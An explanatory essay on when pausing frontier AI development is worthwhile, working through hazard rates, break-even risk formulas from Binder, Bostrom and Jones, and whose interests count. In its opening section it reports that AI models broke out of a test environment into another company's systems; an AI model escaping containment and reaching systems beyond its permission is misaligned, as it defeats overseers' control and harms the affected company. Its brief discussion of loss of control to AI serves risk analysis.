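# How the level of AI risk determines the value of pausing frontier development

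## What a pause buys and what it costs

A pause in frontier AI development is a period in which no one trains AI models more capable than any that exist or does the research that leads to them. People can still use existing models, and researchers can still work on making them safer. The case for pausing is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that safety researchers could make one less likely if they had more time. The case against is that, in the meantime, people die waiting for treatments that better AI might have found, dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war persist, and the other gains from faster progress are delayed. Whether a particular pause is worthwhile depends on the size of these benefits and harms, which several researchers have tried to estimate.

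The question became practical in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

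The letter asks for mechanisms for a future slowdown and does not call for one now, which is less than many people assumed. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which printed the full text. Some company leaders have gone further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to pace development. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

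### Pausing, pacing and halting

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats a pause as the extreme case, where a lab stops capability research altogether instead of giving it a smaller share of computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and notes that AI under a pacing regime might still improve much faster than it does today. We can therefore learn little about the value of pacing from a calculation for a one-year pause until somebody specifies how much progress slows and for how long.

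Pauses that stop frontier development also differ in how much safety research they allow. In the simplest version in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for safety research. Another version moves computing power from capability research to safety research. In the scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge still grows during the first kind of pause, because developers learn from the models they have in use, but at half its usual pace. During the second kind, it grows at a little over twice its usual pace. Gan assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but a fourfold difference between two pauses of equal length is reason enough to ask what researchers would do during a pause.

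A pause delays the benefits of more capable AI, while a permanent halt gives them up. Politicians sometimes ask for both at once. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development.

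Other proposals fall between the two. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. That is a pause of unknown length, and it becomes a permanent halt if the consensus never comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay. The calculation depends on whether and when development resumes.

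### Hazard rates and probabilities

Below, "catastrophe" means either human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control to AI. People could survive a loss of control, so it must be clear which outcome a result counts. Bostrom counts extinction, while Gan counts loss of control.

Many of the models describe catastrophe with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate is 1 percent a month. Over a year the months add up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and this sum is the cumulative hazard. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is slightly lower than 12 percent, because the danger in December only matters if the world got through January to November. Treat each month as a separate 1 percent gamble and the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. Cut the year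 into ever shorter slices, keeping the total hazard at 0.12, and the chance of survival settles at e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, where e is the constant 2.718. The general rule is that a cumulative hazard H gives a probability

P = 1 − e^(−H),

which here comes to about 11 percent.

Converting cumulative hazard to probability barely changes numbers this small, but it changes large ones considerably. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a 75 percent probability, and doubling the hazard raises that only to 94 percent, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can be above 1. In Gan's scenario, the rate reaches 1.2 per month in the last days of unrestrained development, and a month at that constant rate would carry a probability of about 70 percent.

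Hazards are worth using because they can be added together. If AI contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over some period and everything else contributes 0.05, the total is 0.17, which converts to a probability of just under 16 percent. Adding the two probabilities directly would double-count futures in which both disasters would have happened.

### State risk and step risk

Slowing down affects different dangers differently, and people usually sort them into state risk and step risk. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having a certain model in use. An asteroid impact is a state risk, and one is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. Step risk comes from advancing to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014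 book *Superintelligence*; other writers, following the philosopher Toby Ord, call step risk "transition risk."

Gan illustrates the two kinds of risk with a mountain climber, who faces cold and thin air every day spent high up and a possible fall on every stretch climbed. If one climber takes twice as many days as another on the same route, the slower one is exposed to the cold for twice as long but, in this simplified picture, has the same overall risk of falling because both climb the same stretches. A rest day removes the risk of falling while it lasts, but the climber is still exposed to the cold.

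This counts against delaying AI. Spreading the same capability gains over more months adds state risk without changing step risk, and a pause only postpones the step risk. If these were the only considerations, slowing down could only increase the total risk.

Acclimatization changes the answer, because days spent on the mountain adapt a climber's body and protect it at every higher altitude. Safety knowledge plays the same role in AI. It consists of methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for seeing what happens inside them, and for testing them. In Gan's models, what researchers learn today lowers both kinds of danger for later, stronger systems. A delay offers protection only if researchers learn during it. They then reach each level of capability with more knowledge but also spend more months there, so the net effect on risk depends on whether the added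 knowledge lowers risk more than the extra months raise it.

The simplest models put all the AI risk into a single launch, when a superintelligent system goes into use and proves safe or unsafe. Bostrom grants that real deployment would probably be more gradual, but defends the simplification as a way to see the structure of the problem. Because AI poses no danger before the launch in such a model, a pause looks safer than it would if AI systems already in use could cause a catastrophe.

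### The balance

A launch model still has to count the dangers of waiting that come from elsewhere. Background risk is danger during the wait that does not come from the AI transition, such as ordinary death, pandemics and nuclear war. With that, the value of a delay can go into one line:

value of a year of delay = AI risk that safety work removes − risk that waiting adds − lives and benefits lost to slower progress.

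The first term, the intended benefit of the pause, depends on how much AI risk there is to begin with and on the rate of safety progress, meaning the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

The second term covers disasters that could strike everyone during the extra year, whether from AI models already in use or from something unrelated. It is easy to overlook because standing still sounds safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stagnation is itself dangerous if any risky technology already exists, and that further development can lower the total risk by producing technical remedies and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. This argument concerns technology in general and does not settle the case of frontier AI, where the next step may be far more dangerous than the present state. But it does mean that setting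 this term to zero requires a justification. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that a superintelligent system that worked as intended could help defend against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI, so launching it later would also delay that protection.

The third term covers deaths that happen one at a time and benefits that come late. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That figure is an upper limit on the deaths a day of delay could allow, since AI would have to prevent every death immediately to save that many people. IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures for diseases among the other benefits that a slowdown would delay. Ordinary death should be counted only once in the sum, although it is also a background risk and so could fit in both the second and the third term.

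Bostrom compares deciding when to build superintelligence to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but each day carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and those chances accumulate. He offers this as a correction to people who liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where declining to play carries no risk. The analogy fits the structure of the problem, but it is contestable because a patient who never has the operation dies, whereas humanity without superintelligence loses its present members and continues through their descendants. How much that difference matters depends on whose interests one counts.

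### Why the level of risk is not enough

Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk, whatever its level. A year's delay would then lower a 50 percent risk by 5 percentage points, but a 1 percent risk by only 0.1 of a point. Suppose also that the delay's downsides, from the second and third terms together, are as bad as one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk. If the risk is 50 percent, the delay's benefit exceeds its downsides by four points, but if the risk is 1 percent, the downsides are ten times as large as the benefit.

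Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk and how much the pause costs. If the risk is still 50 percent but a year of safety work removes only a hundredth of it, a one-year pause saves half a percentage point and costs one, so it is not worthwhile. The pause is also not worthwhile if safety work progresses at the earlier, faster rate but the cost rises to six points. Two people can therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and disagree about a pause without either making an arithmetic error.

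Each year of work also reduces the risk by less than the year before. At the faster rate, a second year starts from a risk of 45 percent and removes 4.5 points, and a third removes about 4. A delay that is clearly worthwhile at first can therefore stop being worthwhile later, even if nothing has gone wrong.

"A tenth of the risk" can mean a tenth of the probability, as in the example, or a tenth of the cumulative hazard, as in Gan's models, and people comparing models can confuse the two. At a risk of 1 percent there is practically no difference. At 50 percent, cutting the cumulative hazard by a tenth lowers the probability by about 3.6 points, to 46.4 percent, while cutting the probability itself by a tenth lowers it by 5 points.

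The next step is to turn this balance into a formula for the best length of delay and the break-even risk, the level at which the gains and losses from a little more delay are equal. We then have to choose whose interests count, because that decides how to weigh a catastrophe against ordinary deaths. After that, we need estimates of the losses from a year of delay, the speed of safety work and the danger that continues during a pause. Rivals who keep going, a rush when the pause ends and a pause that never ends can each change the result, so we have to include them before applying the calculation to conflicting risk estimates to find which levels of risk justify a pause.

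## Calculating the break-even risk and the best length of delay

We can express the balance between the gains and losses of a pause as a formula if we assume that superintelligence arrives in a single launch and that somebody can choose the date. Binder's 2021 model does this with very little mathematics. In the model, success means only that humanity survives and launches a system that works as intended, so the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out first.

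### When only human survival counts

Write δ (delta) for the background extinction rate, the chance per year that something other than AI kills everyone. Write p for the AI risk, here the probability that a launch causes human extinction, and γ (gamma) for the rate of safety progress. If the risk of launching today is p0, the risk of launching after t years is

p(t) = p0 × e^(−γt).

A launch after t years succeeds only if humanity is still there to carry it out and the system then proves safe. A constant hazard δ over t years leaves a survival probability of e^(−δt), so

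chance of success = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting shrinks the first factor and raises the second. Suppose humanity has reached year t and is considering a slightly longer wait. Per year of waiting, it runs a chance δ of extinction, which only makes a difference in the futures where the launch would have gone well. That takes δ(1 − p) off the chance of success. Safety work meanwhile adds γp. Waiting therefore pays as long as γp is greater than δ(1 − p), and collecting the terms in p gives

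p > δ / (δ + γ).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. With a background extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, it is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent. At those rates, humanity should delay a system with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and launch one with a 0.5 percent chance.

This standard implies long delays. At that rate of progress, a risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 30 years to fall to 1 percent, and one that starts at 50 percent takes about 39. The delays are shorter for anyone who faces more background danger. If a government cares mainly about its own survival and estimates a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, its break-even risk is 9 percent, so it would launch well before humanity as a whole should want it to.

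If safety work achieves nothing (γ = 0), the break-even risk is 100 percent, so under the model it is better to launch even a system that is 99 percent likely to kill everyone. This odd result arises because a constant background rate, however small, eventually makes extinction certain, while launching offers a 1 percent chance of success. I would not rely on it, because a society with thousands of years to spare might well find ways to lower the background rate.

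### When ordinary deaths count too

Bostrom also assumes a single launch, but his goal is to maximize the total years of life that people alive today can expect. This makes ordinary death the main loss from waiting. The basic version of his model counts every year of life equally, regardless of its quality or when it comes.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. That is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. If the same fraction of people dies every year, the average remaining life is one divided by that fraction, just as a die with a one-in-six chance of showing a six takes six rolls on average to show one. The death rate before launch, m0, is therefore 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. (Whether that is the right figure is a separate question.)

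Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's death rate at about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This post-launch rate, m1, is 1/1400 a year, or roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

The rate of safety progress, r, has the same role as γ. If a year of safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk, then r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The risk is then multiplied by e^(−r) = 1 − g over a full year. For progress of 10 percent a year, r is 0.105.

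The expected remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × (1 / m1).

The part before the plus sign covers life before the launch. A share e^(−m0·s) of today's people is still alive after s years, and adding up that share from now until the launch gives (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0. For a ten-year wait this comes to 8.8 years, because some people die before the launch. The rest of the formula covers life after the launch, multiplying the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

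To find the best date, take a person who is alive on the planned launch day and consider a slightly longer wait. Per year of waiting:

- The person gains one year of ordinary life.
- The AI risk falls by r·p, and since a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, this adds r·p/m1 years.
- The person dies before the launch with probability m0 and loses a future worth (1 − p)/m1 years.

Waiting pays while the two gains exceed the loss:

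1 + r·p/m1 > m0·(1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying everything by m1 and moving the terms in p to the left gives p(m0 + r) > m0 − m1. The two sides are equal at the

break-even risk = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

Differentiating E(t) and setting the result to zero gives the same answer. The best delay is the time that safety work needs to bring the risk from p0 down to the break-even level. Solving p0·e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) for t gives

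t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ].

If the risk is at or below the break-even level already, the logarithm is zero or negative and the best delay is none.

For example, suppose safety progress is 10 percent a year and the risk is 50 percent. Waiting then gains about 75 years of life per year of delay (one year of ordinary life and 74 from the lower AI risk) and loses 17.5. At a risk of 5 percent, the gain is only 8 years and the loss is 33, because there is less AI risk to remove and a more promising future to miss. At 20 percent, the two are nearly equal, with a gain of 30.5 and a loss of 28. The break-even risk is 19 percent.

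### Why the two models disagree

At the same rate of safety progress, Binder's model gives a break-even risk of 1 percent and Bostrom's gives 19 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the annual risk each uses. Binder's example assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction (δ), while Bostrom's model uses an individual's annual chance of dying (m0), which is 2.5 percent. If m1 is zero, as it would be if successful superintelligence abolished death, Bostrom's break-even risk becomes m0/(m0 + r), which is Binder's formula with m0 in place of δ. Whether to use the risk of extinction or the individual's risk of dying depends on whose interests count.

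The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years after launch has little effect on the basic model's results. With an infinite lifespan, the break-even risk at 10 percent progress rises only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, and a 50 percent risk still calls for a nine-year delay. A longer future makes it worse to die while waiting, but it also makes it worse to die in a botched launch, and the two effects almost cancel. One reader of Bostrom's paper called the number arbitrary and claimed, contrary to these figures, that a million or a billion years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, and answered that his later, more elaborate models do not behave that way.

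A much smaller benefit does change the result. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, perhaps because aging proved incurable, the break-even risk would fall to about 6 percent. The best delay for a 20 percent risk would then be 11 years instead of 8 months. So the case for an early launch depends on a large gain in lifespan, though 200 years would support it nearly as strongly as 1,400.

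### Break-even risks and best delays

The table applies the two formulas with Bostrom's death rates. "None" means that launching at once gives the most expected years of life.

| Safety progress per year | Break-even risk | Best delay at 5% risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
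| 5% | 32% | none | none | 8.8 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, which seems to be a copy of the neighboring cell. A reader who recomputed Bostrom's figures got 31.4, and so does the formula.)

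The break-even formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a risk estimate how fast safety work must go for any delay to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50 percent, safety work must remove 2.3 percent of the remaining danger each year. The required rate rises to 9 percent if the risk is 20 percent, 20 percent if it is 10 percent, 37 percent if it is 5 percent, and 91 percent if it is 1 percent. This form of the result may be more useful, because someone who is unsure about the rate of progress can often still say whether it is above or below the threshold.

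### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the delay

In the 50 percent column, the best delay rises from zero to more than nine years, then falls to less than two, as safety work gets faster. When safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, the first year of waiting lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point. This adds about 7 years of expected life, but deaths during the wait take away 17.5, and each later year of waiting is no better. When safety work removes 90 percent a year, waiting is extremely valuable at first, but after 20 months the risk is down to 1 percent, so little is left to remove.

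The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety progress is 7 or 8 percent a year. With a starting risk of 80 percent, it peaks at about 20 years, when progress is only 2.5 percent a year, because there is so much danger to remove that even slow work justifies a wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent, it peaks at a little over three years, when progress is about 25 percent a year.

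A short best delay therefore does not mean the launch will be safe. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best choice in the model is to launch at 50 percent risk when progress is very slow and at 1 percent risk when it is very fast. In the slow case, an early launch is best because waiting would not reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

### How much the exact length matters

Delays somewhat shorter or longer than the best one can give almost the same expected years of life. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching today gives 1,120 expected years, and waiting the recommended 8 months adds less than one. On these assumptions, it matters little whether the delay is zero, eight months or a year and a half. The reader who found the misprint calculated that even an 11-year wait would lower the total by only a tenth, to about 1,008. In the model, a quarter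 of today's population dies during those 11 years, but the risk for everyone else falls from 20 percent to 6, which makes up for more than half of the loss.

The choice of delay matters much more at a 50 percent risk. Launching today gives 700 expected years, a one-year delay gives 752, and the best delay, 9.4 years, gives about 910. Delays of five and 15 years both give about 875. The total drops back below 700 only after about 28 years. The best delay is thus much shorter than the longest delay that beats launching today, and a pause that overshoots the optimum by several years can still be far better than no pause.

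The simplest way to evaluate a pause of fixed length is to compare E(0) with E(t) directly, without calculating t*. With 10 percent progress, postponing the launch by one year lowers expected life by 25 years at a 5 percent risk, barely changes it at 20 percent and raises it by 52 years at 50 percent. The break-even risk for a one-year delay is 19.6 percent. This is slightly above the formula's 18.6 percent because the formula applies only to the next day of delay, and later days of the same year are worth less.

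### When never launching is best

Bostrom also compares launching now with never launching. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching is better while x is below about 97 percent. The break-even formula gives the same limit when r is zero. If nothing ever lowers the risk, delaying a launch has no benefit, so the best choice is to launch now if the risk is below 97 percent and never if it is above. If safety work makes any progress, never launching is no longer the best choice, even above 97 percent. At a 99 percent risk and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 58 years and then launch.

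### Common errors

When a reader took the 97 percent limit for a level of risk worth accepting, Bostrom replied that it shows only when launching raises life expectancy and leaves out many important factors. Even within the basic model, the limit can't be used to judge a pause, because it leaves out the option of launching later. At a 50 percent risk, life expectancy is 700 years if the launch happens now and 40 years if it never happens, but waiting nine years to launch gives a higher life expectancy than either.

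A launch risk is also incurred once, not every year. Someone who enters a one-off risk of 20 percent as 20 percent per year will conclude that five years of development carry a 67 percent risk and that the first year of a pause reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. In a launch model, a year's delay reduces the risk only through the safety work done in that year. If that work removes 10 percent of the risk, the reduction is 2 points, and if nobody does any safety work, there is no reduction. The reverse mistake is to treat the background rate as a one-off, which ignores that an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to 3 percent over 30 years.

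Confusing percentages with percentage points causes a similar error. Five years of safety progress at 10 percent a year reduce a 50 percent risk to about 30 percent, whereas subtracting 10 percentage points a year would reduce it to zero. Using g in place of r is a smaller error and matters little when progress is slow, but at 90 percent progress a year it gives a break-even risk of 2.6 percent instead of 1.0 percent.

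The formula for the best delay assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today, which nobody can yet do. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, that the launch is five years away without a pause, and that safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The risk at launch will then be about 30 percent, and the best additional delay is 4.4 years, compared with 9.4 years if the launch were possible today. When people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, they usually mean the risk at the launch they expect, after the safety work done before it. The value of a pause should be calculated from that estimate, without subtracting five years from the resulting delay, because that would count the same safety work twice.

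If the model gives a best delay of three years today, it will give two years next year, provided that whoever runs it enters the new risk. The break-even risk will be the same, but a year of safety work will have brought the actual risk closer to it. Another of Bostrom's readers worried that the model would give three years again, and that a launch would never come, because people next year would still have 40 years left on average. That would happen if safety work stalled or if people kept entering the old estimate.

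In the basic model, safety progress is steady and E(t) has a single peak, so once further delay stops raising expected life, it never raises it again. In more complicated models with uneven progress, E(t) can fall and then rise. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, and safety researchers achieve nothing in the first year but halve the risk in the second. A one-year delay lowers expected life from 1,120 years to 1,093, but a two-year delay raises it to about 1,200. Someone who considers only the one-year delay will wrongly reject any pause. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends an economic model by Chad Jones to allow for pauses, had this problem. A correction in August 2025 explained that the code had found a local optimum instead of the best pause overall, and that new code found non-zero pauses to be best in some cases.

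Finally, an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI has to be converted before it can be used as p, which Bostrom notes can stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. If that chance is 40 percent and losing control would kill half of humanity, p is 20 percent. This conversion assumes that survivors still get the full 1,400 years, which is hard to believe of people living under an AI that nobody controls. It also treats the certain death of a fifth of humanity as equal to a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. People alive today lose the same expected years of life in both cases, but only the second could leave no future generations.

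## Choosing whose interests the calculation counts

At a 20 percent launch risk, the best delay is about 30 years if the aim is for humanity to survive, but only about 8 months if the aim is to give the people now alive as many years of life as possible. Both figures are based on the rates used above (a background extinction rate of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year).

Each plan does badly by the standard that favors the other. The chance that humanity survives and gets a superintelligence that works as intended is 81 percent with an 8-month wait and 96 percent with a 30-year wait. But during the 30-year wait, slightly more than half of the people alive today die before the launch, and the average expected life for everyone alive today is about 680 years instead of 1,120.

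Even a large change in the risk estimate doesn't close this gap. Someone who counts life-years and puts the risk at 95 percent should wait 15 years, half as long as someone who wants humanity to survive and puts the risk at 20 percent. The second person would have to lower their risk estimate to just over 1 percent to arrive at an 8-month delay.

A calculation that counts only the life-years of people now alive reflects a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. An impersonal view counts all lives, including people not yet born. If the future could be very long, nearly all the lives at stake are future ones, so humanity's survival is a good proxy for what matters on the impersonal view.

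### Trading delay against extinction

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the classic impersonal argument that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should maximize safety rather than speed. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay forgoes some of them. But a year's delay loses only one year of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilization could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years of delay.

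That exchange rate assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. At a background extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly be extinct long before 10 million years were up. If a launch has an 80 percent chance of going well, each year of waiting lowers that chance by 0.08 percentage points, so a one-point gain in safety justifies about 12 years of delay. On the impersonal view, lost time counts for almost nothing but background extinction still counts in full, so the best delay in the example is 30 years rather than millions.

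A supporter of PauseAI, a campaign to halt frontier development, used the same reasoning to compare superintelligence in 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. The supporter estimated a 50 percent chance of a good outcome at the earlier date and 70 percent at the later one. They valued a good outcome at 100 in 2034 and 99 in 2100, subtracting 1 to account for all the deaths and suffering in the meantime. The expected values are 50 and about 69. With these values, delay would be better even if it raised the chance of success only from 50 percent to 51.

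The estimate leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilization before 2100. A background rate of 0.1 percent a year lowers the 69 to 65, and a rate of about 0.5 percent a year would cancel the advantage. A bigger weakness is that the estimate assumes the 20-point improvement in safety. If 66 years of work achieved nothing, the delay would be a small loss.

### Whether a future run by AIs has value

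Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might leave a civilization of AIs behind, and some utilitarians argue that this undermines the usual case for delay. If those AIs had experiences or preferences that matter morally, their civilization could contain as much well-being as a human one. On this argument, anyone who still regards the loss of humanity as the loss of nearly everything of value is favoring one species over others, which utilitarians traditionally refuse to do.

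On this argument, the main harm of an AI catastrophe is the deaths of people alive today, who also have a lot to lose from a delay. One defender of this position considered a 2 percent extinction risk that a ten-year pause would cut to 1 percent. The pause would save 1 percent of the population in expectation, while about 680 million people, or 8 percent, would die of other causes during it. The comparison assumes, generously, that AI would have prevented all those deaths from the first day. An opponent agreed that if future people count for nothing, a pause would have to remove roughly one percentage point of risk a year to be worthwhile, but expected it to remove more than that.

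Opponents also questioned whether an AI civilization would be worth much, since nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious, and their goals might have little to do with anything people value, whereas each human generation shares most of its values with the next. The defender answered that AIs trained on human writing might instead have lives at least as valuable as ours, but conceded that a utilitarian could consistently favor delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or that an AI takeover would cause great suffering.

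Suppose a future run by AIs is worth a fraction v of a human one. In the survival formula, an AI catastrophe then loses only 1 − v of the value, so the break-even risk is the old one divided by 1 − v. If v is one half, the break-even risk rises from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the best delay for a 20 percent risk falls from 30 years to 23. Launching at a 20 percent risk would make sense only if an AI future were worth at least about 95 percent of a human one. To overturn the impersonal case, one would therefore have to expect the future AIs build to be nearly as good as ours, or better, and not just think that AIs might matter morally.

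### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

For people already alive, Bostrom refines the basic model with a discount rate ρ (rho), which makes a year of life worth less the further off it is. It stands for pure impatience, because the death rates already cover the chance of not living that long. The steps that gave the earlier formula now give

break-even risk = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r).

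With 10 percent safety progress, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 19 percent to 15 percent. Discounting favors waiting because it reduces 1,400 years of life after a launch to the equivalent of 33 years, but barely reduces the value of the next year of ordinary life. The change is fairly small for the same reason that the assumed lifespan has little effect.

Superintelligence might also make life better. At a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risk rises from 15 to 25 percent if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 32 percent if it is ten times as good. No improvement can raise it above 34 percent, so making life after the launch even better, like making it even longer, soon stops changing the best launch date.

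Better lives after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people prefer to wait longer if life after the launch is no better than now, because they care most about not dying soon, but if it is much better, they want the improvement sooner. At 10 percent safety progress, the reversal comes when life after the launch is about 23 percent better than today.

Many people would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that they value later years less than earlier ones. Bostrom uses health economists' estimates to make the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling that length then multiplies the value by only about 1.7. This makes people somewhat more cautious. There is also no longer a single break-even risk, because the value of more time depends on how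 much a person has already had.

The table adds these changes one at a time, with safety progress at 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 25% | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | varies | about 1 year | 8.4 years |

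Together, these adjustments change the best delay by a few years at most, far less than the 30 years that follow from caring about humanity's survival.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People with different life expectancies have conflicting interests in when to launch, and a calculation based on the average death rate leaves this out. The basic formula can describe one person if their own death rate replaces the average. Someone who expects to live ten more years has a break-even risk of 48 percent, and someone who expects to live 60 more has one of 13 percent. At a launch risk of 20 percent, the first person should want a launch today and the second should want to wait four years. At 50 percent, the first should want to wait four months and the second 13 years. The gap is probably wider in reality, because the formula spreads a young person's chance of dying evenly over time, although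 most of it lies decades ahead.

A government might give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. On average, people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their lifespans are shorter.

The conclusion depends on what makes someone badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The young then have the strongest claim, because a botched launch could deprive them of years the old have already had, and the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients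 aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how much people would value another year after centuries of life.

Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their relatives roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

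### When AI brings wealth as well as longer lives

People also stand to gain income, and economists have long compared income with the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. Judging by the value Americans place on their lives, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner turns the AI on. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and the planner would never turn it on.

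As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra income loses its value. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

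A second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. The planner can adopt the AI now or never. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, including in the extreme case where AI makes everyone infinitely rich.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
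| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility has a curvature of 2, infinite wealth raises a person's welfare by only a sixth, and ordinary economic growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway, so hardly any extinction risk is worth taking for it. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra wealth does. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, therefore raises the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 30 percent. Unless the curvature is close to 1, the case for accepting a large risk depends on medicine rather than growth.

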